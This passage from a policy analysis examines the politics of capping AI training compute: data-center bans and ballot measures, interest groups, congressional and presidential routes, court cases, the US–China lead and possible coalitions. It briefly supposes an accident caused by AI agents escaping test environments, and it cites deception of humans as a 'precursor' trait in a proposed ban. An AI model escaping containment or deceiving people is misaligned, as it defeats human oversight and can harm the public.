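| Texas | The state began auditing requests for grid connections in August and froze environmental permits in September | Grid connections and permits, including those for on-site power |
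| Oregon | The state widened an earlier freeze on the use of state land in October | State land, and air and water-discharge permits until July 2027 |

City rules vary even more. Edmond, Oklahoma, won't accept building or rezoning applications for data centers until June 30, 2027. Memphis, where SpaceX's AI division built its first large data center, rejected an 18-month pause in a tied vote and then adopted a 135-day one. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that Boise stopped "mega data centers" although nobody had applied to build one.

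Voters are harsher on data centers than most officials. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that voters favored limits in 46 of the 47 local measures decided by mid-November 2026. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones on November 3. They also voted down 13 measures that favored data centers. These results don't show how the whole country would vote, because measures reach the ballot mainly in towns that are already fighting over a project. Some of the measures were also non-binding.

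So far the restrictions have delayed little construction. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, estimated in October that three projects would probably be late. Together they account for 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoria, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That is equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts the firm expected to open in 2027. The estimate does not include the Texas permit freeze.

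Construction planned for 2028 is more vulnerable because most of it has not started. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) covers the 20 major-party nominees for governor in ten important data-center states. Nine, split about evenly between the parties, wanted a pause, and the other eleven wanted conditions on building. The states where at least one nominee wanted a pause had roughly 30 of the 62 gigawatts planned nationally for 2028. Texas alone has almost 30% of the national total. If its freeze lasted until the legislature's regular session ends in May 2027, developers there would lose about eight months.

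Bernie Sanders wants a national halt to the construction of new data centers. Under his bill of March 25, the halt would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labor protections (Bernard, 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June. By late July, neither party's congressional leaders had endorsed a national halt, according to Cama.

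### What each group wants

| Group | Main fear | What it has asked for | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organizations | Losing control of AI | Standards, pauses, bans and limits on compute | Experts, draft laws and some money |
| Opponents of local data centers | Noise, pollution and water use | Bans, moratoria and local referendums | Local votes and delay |
| Electricity customers | Higher bills | Data centers that pay their own costs | Votes in every district |
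| Labor unions | Lost jobs | Limits on AI at work, and union jobs on building sites | Strikes, members and campaign money |
| Religious leaders | Loss of human dignity and responsibility | Human oversight and international institutions | Moral authority and organized congregations |
| Populists in both parties | The power of large technology companies | A national halt, or local control | Bills, publicity and committed voters |

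AI safety organizations come closest to asking for a growth cap, but they don't agree on one. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. AI Futures Project would reserve shares of compute for customers and safety research. These organizations have few members compared with unions or churches. Their best-known source of election money in 2026 was Anthropic, which makes it easier for opponents to call their proposals regulatory capture.

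Bernard notes that dislike of AI itself is a common motive among activists against local data centers but is almost entirely absent from state bills. The likely reason is that a city council has power over land and noise but not over how a company trains its models. Not all environmental groups want a national halt. Food & Water Watch does, but Cama found that the Sierra Club had not endorsed one and was focusing on making data centers disclose their power and water use.

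Electricity customers have the most votes of these groups and ask for the least. In November 2025, after a campaign about power bills, Georgia voters replaced two members of the commission that sets rates. New Jersey has since passed a law requiring special rules for data centers to protect other customers from higher costs. If households pay a fair price for electricity, they have no reason as customers to care how much computation a company uses.

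Unions can disrupt an industry more directly than any other group here, but they have mostly used that power to control how employers use AI. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. In the spring, 41% of employed people surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI. A growth cap might postpone those losses, but existing models could still replace people. Construction unions want more building, but New York's order could help them get better terms because the state will use the pause to write a guide for local negotiations over wages, apprenticeships and agreements with unions.

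Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI in May 2026. According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists in October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that the world needed institutions, especially international ones, to put ethical principles into practice. A cap is one of many rules that such an arrangement could include. Republicans who told Fox News' pollsters that the United States should act alone might dislike his support for international institutions.

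Populists on the left and right agree more on whom they oppose than on what policy they want. Berkowitz reports that Sanders has gone beyond data centers and wants to make the most advanced AI illegal. On the right, Senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that new data centers build their own power supply. Other Republicans, including Tom Tiffany, the party's nominee for governor of Wisconsin, promise local control. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* reports that Tiffany and others voted in 2025 for a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI rules. The source is partisan, and the ban did not mention data centers, but the votes suggest that some of these positions are recent and might not last.

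### Why these demands do not add up to a growth cap

A ban on new buildings would have to be nearly complete before it limited the largest training runs. Training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days would take about 325,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that came out in 2022, if each chip did about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 450 megawatts, or 1.2% of the capacity due to open in the United States in 2027. If opponents blocked nine tenths of that construction, the rest could still power eight such runs at once.

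A complete national ban on building would eventually limit the largest runs. On the current trend, these would need 25 times as much compute two years later, which would take about 11 gigawatts with the same chips and less with newer ones. Developers could also take capacity from customers or build abroad. Even a complete ban might therefore restrict customers, universities and small companies well before it restricted the developers that worry safety groups most.

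Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that demand for computing persists after a local ban and the data center just goes elsewhere. This is a good objection to local bans as a way of slowing AI, but a poor one to the neighbors' reasons for wanting a ban, since they mainly wanted the data center to go elsewhere.

A training cap would disappoint people who live near data centers for the opposite reason. Developers could keep building and use the chips to serve customers, so a town would have the same noise and the same demand for water and electricity. A candidate who promised to limit the growth of training compute to 1.6 times a year would not be addressing residents' complaints.

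Companies can also satisfy local groups without training any less. The White House's February draft of its pledge on power costs also called for less noise and traffic and, where possible, lower electricity prices nearby, according to PYMNTS's *White House Eyes Voluntary Agreement with AI Companies on Data Center Costs* (2026). Some developers now offer credits on household bills. If the owner of the $41 billion campus in the earlier example gave 20,000 nearby households $500 each a year, it would spend $10 million a year, about 0.2% of the campus's yearly depreciation. Job guarantees would cost far more, but they would also remove much of the unions' reason to support a cap.

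WilmerHale notes that many moratoria end when a government adopts permanent standards. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) recommends using moratoria this way, to collect information and bring residents and companies together. A local moratorium can therefore count as a success if construction resumes on better terms. Sanders's bill and the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* would halt construction until broader national protections are in place, and a growth cap could conceivably be one of them. But a Congress that wanted to end the halt quickly would have good reason to choose something milder than a cap.

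### Small groups with large stakes

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a majority can lose to a much smaller group. A law that benefits everyone also benefits people who did nothing to get it passed. In a large group, each person's share of the benefit is usually too small to justify the effort, so most people wait for others to act. A member of a small group may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign alone.

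Suppose a growth cap would be worth $100 billion to 260 million American adults, and a $100 million campaign would raise its chance of passing by one percentage point. The campaign would be worth $1 billion to the public, ten times its cost, but only $3.85 to each person. Now suppose a chipmaker expected to lose $20 billion from the same cap. Lowering the chance by one point would be worth $200 million to that company, so it would gladly spend $100 million without any allies. (All these figures are illustrative.)

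Lobbying reports largely fit Olson's prediction. Food & Water Watch, one of the most outspoken opponents of data centers, spent less than $5,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Pacific Gas and Electric spent more than 700 times as much, though that total covers all its issues. In Texas, Hill County became the first county to adopt a moratorium, and a developer sued it for $100 million. The commissioners repealed the moratorium two weeks after passing it. Their legal case was weak, since Texas counties generally can't control land use, but a small county also had little reason to risk that much money.

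The ballot results fit Olson's argument better than they appear to, because the people living near a proposed data center are a fairly small group with a lot at stake. They know one another, and each may expect to lose sleep or some of their home's value. Petitions and referendums also make it easy for them to act. In Clarksville, Arkansas, petitions with 425 signatures each forced votes, due on December 1, on two bond plans worth up to $55 billion in total. A training cap would offer no group of neighbors such a concentrated benefit, because everyone in the world would share whatever safety it provided.

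Olson also acknowledged that large groups can act if they are already organized for another purpose. Unions and churches don't have to persuade each member to join a campaign about AI, because their members have already joined for other reasons, such as wages or worship. If their leaders decided to campaign for a compute limit, they would be more valuable allies for safety organizations than polls alone suggest.

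Broad opposition has beaten the AI industry in Washington at least once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a House-passed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, although much of the industry wanted the ban. But the victory owed much to organized groups. State officials stood to lose powers, and the National Conference of State Legislatures had warned Congress that the ban could stop states from regulating data centers.

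Public fear of radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The danger was easy to understand and reached almost every household through milk. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but the nuclear powers moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out most of its tests after signing. Much of the public pressure faded because governments had dealt with the part of the arms race that people could see. Cheaper electricity and quieter data centers could weaken opposition to AI in the same way.

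A serious AI accident could give millions of people a reason to demand limits at once, much as fallout from nuclear tests did. Safety organizations would then have more influence than their size suggests, because they have proposals ready and most other groups don't. But legislators would probably look first for a rule that addressed the accident. After an attack by escaped AI agents, for example, they might require better-secured test environments without limiting training compute.

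## How a binding cap could be enacted, and by whom

A serious accident might make limits on AI popular, but someone would still need the legal power to impose them. Congress, the president, a state, or a court could restrict training, as could the United States and China acting together. Americans tried most of these routes in 2026, but no attempt has limited the growth of training compute.

### An act of Congress

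A cap set by federal law would be the hardest kind to undo, but opponents could also block it most easily. Democrats won both chambers in November and could hold 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026). A minority can prevent a vote on most bills unless 60 senators agree to end debate. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* notes that Republicans therefore needed seven Democrats when they wanted to override state AI laws. If all 56 Democrats supported a cap, they would need four Republicans.

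President Trump could then veto it. To override him, the sponsors would need two thirds of each chamber, including eleven Republican senators. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations in September he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His term runs until January 2029. A cap would probably have the best chance as part of the defense bill, because Congress passes one every year and overrode Trump's veto of it in January 2021.

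Democrats could avoid the filibuster, but not a veto, by writing the cap as a tax. Budget bills need only a simple majority, but their provisions must mainly concern spending or revenue. An outright limit would not qualify, but a steep tax on training compute above a threshold that grew by a factor of 1.6 each year might. However, a company that expected a large enough reward could pay the tax and exceed the threshold anyway.

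None of the prominent bills of 2026 contains a growth cap. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill covers companies that have started or finished training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, which would have to give licensed outside assessors access to their records at any time. A company that met its duties could still train a model of any size.

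The bill would let the Commerce Department suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one. The department could renew an order only on a fresh finding. The largest training runs currently grow by about half in 90 days. A growth cap, by contrast, would restrict models that nobody has trained yet. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter, and a willful violation would also be a crime.

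The FRONTIER Act could make a cap harder to impose, because orders under the Act would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who wanted to limit training under another law would have to give a different reason.

Sanders and Casar's proposed *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* goes much further. It would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, with a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the law and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Advanced development would stop until a new cabinet department had written its rules, and the largest permitted run would not grow during that pause. The department could later choose a growth cap, but the bill sets no FLOP limit.

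The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or help design weapons. Some existing models might already have these traits. Brendan Steinhauser's safety group praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, calling for a "more measured approach," according to Roll Call. If an AI safety group finds the bill too strong, four Republican senators are unlikely to vote for it.

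Congress also struggled to advance milder bills. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but the bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

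The new majority may try harder. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership, wants mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and tighter export controls (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Hickenlooper asked both men to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the superintelligence ban, has called the narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Democratic leaders therefore seem much closer to restricting what AI systems may do than to limiting how much compute companies may use.

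### What a president could do alone

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that asked companies for early access to certain frontier models. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* explains that the order set the access period at 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts, and expressly rejected mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

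So an administration that opposes licensing can still take a leading developer's models off the market without a new law. The episode is weaker evidence that a president could cap training. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, and a company can train a model without giving it to anyone abroad. (American rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign employee as an export, which would give officials some hold over training.)

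AI Futures Project thinks the government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation, though some of the group's proposals may need Congress. A president might try the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defense. President Biden used the act in a 2023 order that made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. A cap would go much further than a reporting rule. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had needed authority from Congress.

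The same act might solve the companies' antitrust problem. Under section 708, companies can make voluntary agreements for national defense at the government's request, and those that follow an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust suits. Federal emergency officials used section 708 in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Companies could agree to limit training compute in the same way if officials decided that slower training served national defense. But the attorney general would have to find that nothing less harmful to competition would work, and this administration has called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging."

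Trump has so far preferred voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with companies on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The six companies' promise of safety teams and outside auditors comes from this accord, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The accord does not limit compute. Officials could ask for a limit in later rounds, but a company could withdraw and the next president could drop the limit, so few lenders would cancel a data center because of it.

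### States and courts

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with the main federal proposal. Even light rules take time to pass. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that California's transparency law, SB 53, passed almost three years after the release of ChatGPT. Training compute that grows fivefold a year increases nearly a hundredfold in that time.

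If a state capped training within its borders, developers would mostly train elsewhere. A rule about sales would be harder to avoid. California, for example, could ban the sale of models that weren't trained within a growth schedule, and no leading developer would want to lose its customers there. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pigs are raised in other states. A court might still treat a limit on a national industry differently.

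A governor could veto a state cap, as California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Supporters could bypass the governor with a ballot initiative, but California normally votes on initiatives only at November general elections in even-numbered years, so the earliest vote would be in 2028.

Congress could also overrule the states. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI, but it might still let them cap compute. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, probably would not, because it would suspend state regulation of AI model development for three years. That draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

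On November 12, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, citing company leaders' own warnings (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). Four of these developers also face a separate suit that accuses them of agreeing to slow down.

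Private plaintiffs who sue under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they lost money or property, and judges sometimes refuse to use that law to decide complicated economic policy. A judge who ruled for the nonprofits could order a halt but would have no obvious basis for choosing a growth factor of 1.6 over 2. The companies might agree to a factor in a settlement, though rivals that did so would expose themselves to more antitrust suits.

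Courts are better at delaying a technology than at controlling how fast it develops. In 1984 a federal judge stopped the University of California from testing genetically modified bacteria on potato plants because officials had not properly studied the environmental effects. Scientists ran the test in 1987.

### How long an American lead would last

Opponents would say that a cap enacted by any of these routes lets China win. Amodei accepts a version of this argument. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because if they slowed down more, a developer in an authoritarian country would have the most powerful AI and they could no longer influence how anyone used it.

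How long the lead lasts depends partly on what American companies do, so it isn't the fixed amount of time assumed in the argument. AI Futures Project estimates that a lead of 4 to 8 months would last about a year if American companies halted, because China would have fewer American advances to copy. If China took 12 months to make 4 to 8 months of normal progress, it would be moving at between a third and two thirds of its usual speed.

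A growth cap is milder than a halt. Using the older estimate that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, a cap of 1.6 would let effective compute grow 4 times a year instead of 12.5 times. On a logarithmic scale, that is

ln(4)/ln(12.5) ≈ 0.55

of the usual speed. American developers would lose about 0.45 months of their lead for every month of the cap if Chinese developers kept their usual pace. The table also gives the result if Chinese progress slowed in proportion to American progress.

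| | United States halts | United States caps growth at 1.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| China keeps its usual pace | 4–8 months until it catches up | 9–18 months |
| China slows as AI Futures Project's estimate implies | About 12 months | About 27 months |

AI Futures Project favors a slowdown, and its one-year figure is a judgment. Chinese developers also do original research and might rely on it more if American progress slowed. The American lead may be shorter than four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the best public American ones, though American companies also have stronger unreleased models. If the lead is three months and China does not slow down, the cap would eliminate it in less than seven months.

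AI Futures Project also argues that slowing down could preserve the lead over China if companies used the time to improve security. A stolen model is worth the same to China however quickly its developer trained it. But a growth cap would not by itself make anyone improve security.

American supporters of a cap therefore have to address the fear that China will catch up. They can lengthen the American lead by tightening controls on chip sales, and some already propose both measures. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants to pause advanced AI development, data-center construction and chip sales to China. Restricting chip sales helps answer the fear about China, but it also gives Nvidia a strong reason to fight a cap on training that might otherwise have cost it little.

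### What China might accept

AI Futures Project thinks an agreement with China could gain years or even decades of time, compared with roughly a year for domestic limits alone. The agreement would take longer to arrange than a domestic cap, because each government would want to inspect the other's data centers, perhaps by installing devices that monitor network traffic or by modifying chips so that they could run models but not train them. Inspectors would also have to look for secret data centers. If the two governments needed a deal before these tools were ready, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips.

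The United States and China would disagree over the form of the limit, much as companies do. A cap on each country's growth from its own base would preserve roughly the nine-to-one American advantage in compute that Parrack estimates, and China would probably resent it as Japan resented the naval ratios of 1922. Under a common ceiling set at the American level, China's compute could grow 2.5 times a year for about five years before reaching the limit. Beijing could therefore sign while giving up almost nothing, but American senators could object for that reason.

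Chinese officials have shown interest in rules for AI. Since 2023 China has required security reviews of many chatbots before companies offer them to the public. Xi Jinping agreed with Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. None of these steps required China to give up any compute. Beijing has objected most strongly to limits on its supply of chips. When Congress took up its export bills in July, China called them a threat to global supply chains. An American offer to relax chip controls in return for inspections might interest Beijing more than any appeal to safety, but Slotkin wants the opposite.

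Chinese companies have mixed interests. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. A company short of chips would lose little from a cap that applied to everyone but was set far above what it could reach, and it might catch up if the cap applied only to American companies. But a cap would leave companies that rely on distillation with weaker American models to learn from. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments that did not limit how large a model they could train.

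American politics may be the bigger obstacle for now. Xi visited Washington in September, and Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards." But Trump described AI that week as a race the United States was winning. A treaty would need votes from 67 senators. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but would still need authority under American law to make companies obey a cap.

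### Four possible coalitions

| Coalition | Likely members | Design they could agree on | Left out | What would split it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers and safety groups | Anthropic, perhaps OpenAI, safety organizations, Democrats such as Van Hollen | A common ceiling on the largest runs, with inference exempt and a gradual start | Residents near data centers, workers, chipmakers | The growth factor |
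| Populists and opponents of data centers | Sanders, Casar, perhaps some Republicans, local groups | A halt to new data centers, which limits total compute | Developers, utilities, construction unions, chipmakers | Better terms for residents; federal or local control |
| Security officials and developers | The Pentagon, the Commerce Department, leading developers | Permits for the largest runs, with exceptions for government work, and tighter chip exports | Nvidia, open-weight developers, entrants | Officials' own demand for stronger AI |
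| Broad coalition after a serious accident | Much of both parties, unions, churches, safety groups, some developers | A short halt, then a cap that expires | Whoever people blame | Time, and arguments about the cause |

A coalition of leading developers and safety groups would have the most expertise. It could start from the FRONTIER Act's definition of a very large developer, which would exempt most entrants at first. Agreeing on a growth limit would be harder. Suppose safety groups asked for a limit of 1.6 times a year and the companies offered 3. After three years, the largest run could be 4 times today's under the first limit and 27 times under the second, compared with 125 times on the current trend. If the supply of chips held growth to 2.5 times a year, the companies' proposed limit would not constrain them. Safety groups might accept it anyway to get a limit into law, hoping to tighten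 it later. The coalition would also have few votes, and critics of regulatory capture would attack it.

Populists and opponents of data centers could bring many more voters to support a cap. The findings in the Office of Senator Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium* appeal to several groups by citing both Demis Hassabis on the speed of the AI revolution and a report that Amazon plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. The call from Slotkin, a former CIA analyst with a moderate record, shows that the idea of a halt has spread beyond the Democratic Party's left wing.

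Republican support is harder to win. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley has joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in pressing for a vote on an AI bill. That doesn't commit Hawley to a national halt or to the large federal department Sanders wants. Many Republicans who oppose a local data center would prefer to let each town decide. A halt could also leave developers' customers without service before it affected the largest training runs, so safety groups might back a narrower rule instead.

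Security officials and developers could act fastest, because officials already have the export powers they used in June. But officials want stronger AI for themselves, and a presidential memorandum in June told national security agencies to adopt AI faster. If the government exempted training runs for its own use from the cap, the exempt companies would mostly be the leading developers, and they could later turn the models they trained for the Pentagon into commercial products. This coalition would be more likely to control who trains the largest models than to limit their size. The developers would also remember that the same officials took Anthropic's models off the market in June.

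Probably only a broad coalition formed after an accident could override a veto before 2029. In a small test of this idea, the July attack on Hugging Face led to letters, essays and Senate talks, but not to a law. To act, Congress would probably need an accident that killed people or did damage most voters could see.

An agency that already had the right powers would help. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new reactors for almost a year. It could do so because reactors needed its license to operate. No American agency has that power over AI training, so a government that wanted to act within days would have to stretch older laws. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would fill part of this gap for a particular model, and 90 days might be long enough for Congress to pass a temporary cap. If Congress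 took much longer, members would start to disagree about whether the accident had anything to do with the size of training runs.

### What supporters could offer opponents

Exempting inference would win over more of the industry than any other concession. But if all inference were exempt, a company could run thousands of AI systems as researchers internally or use its own models to produce training data. Exempting only inference for outside customers, which AI Futures Project treats separately from internal use, would weaken the cap much less. Neither exemption would offer anything to people who object to data centers.

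Auctioning permits wouldn't weaken a cap, but it would lose the support of a leader that expected free permits, and it might not gain much public support. The auction in the earlier example raised $1.9 billion, or about $7 for each American adult. Auctioning permits for total compute would raise far more, but it would require a much broader cap.

Compensation would be expensive. If companies spent $1 trillion on data centers and used them as in the $41 billion campus example, a cap would free 36% of the capacity, and yearly depreciation on that share would be about $45 billion. The companies' losses would be smaller, because much of the $1 trillion is unrelated to frontier training and they could sell inference from the freed chips. The government could limit payments to contracts signed before it announced the cap, because companies might otherwise build data centers partly to claim compensation.

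Shareholders might still demand protection. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion of value in the days after the midterms. Investors may have been reacting partly to the prospect of regulation. Many voters hold these shares in retirement accounts. Long notice before the cap began would protect shareholders more cheaply than payments, but it would give developers time to finish very large runs first.

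An expiry date would reassure people who fear that a cap would outlast its purpose, or that permits would become a kind of property. When Congress ended tobacco quotas in 2004, it paid quota owners and growers about $10 billion in compensation. If permits expired each year, their holders would be less likely to demand similar compensation.

When the cap ends, training runs could jump in size if companies had kept buying chips for inference and then switched them to training. If the cap had limited growth to 1.6-fold a year for three years, returning to the old trend would make the largest run about 31 times bigger. Even if companies' chip stocks had grown only 2.5-fold a year, they could train with nearly four times as much compute as in the last run under the cap. AI Futures Project warns that the collapse of an international agreement could release stored-up compute in the same way. Raising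 the growth factor gradually in the final years would avoid the jump but restrict companies for longer.

Supporters could also write the bill to let the president suspend the cap if Chinese developers came too close to catching up with American ones. This would probably win more votes from security-minded Republicans than any payment to industry. But developers would then gain from exaggerating Chinese progress, and so would officials who never wanted the cap. To limit this, the bill could have an independent body measure the gap on a fixed set of tests and publish the results, and allow a suspension only if the gap shrank to a set number of months. If the American lead is only three months and the bill sets the threshold at three months, the president could suspend the cap as soon as it took effect.
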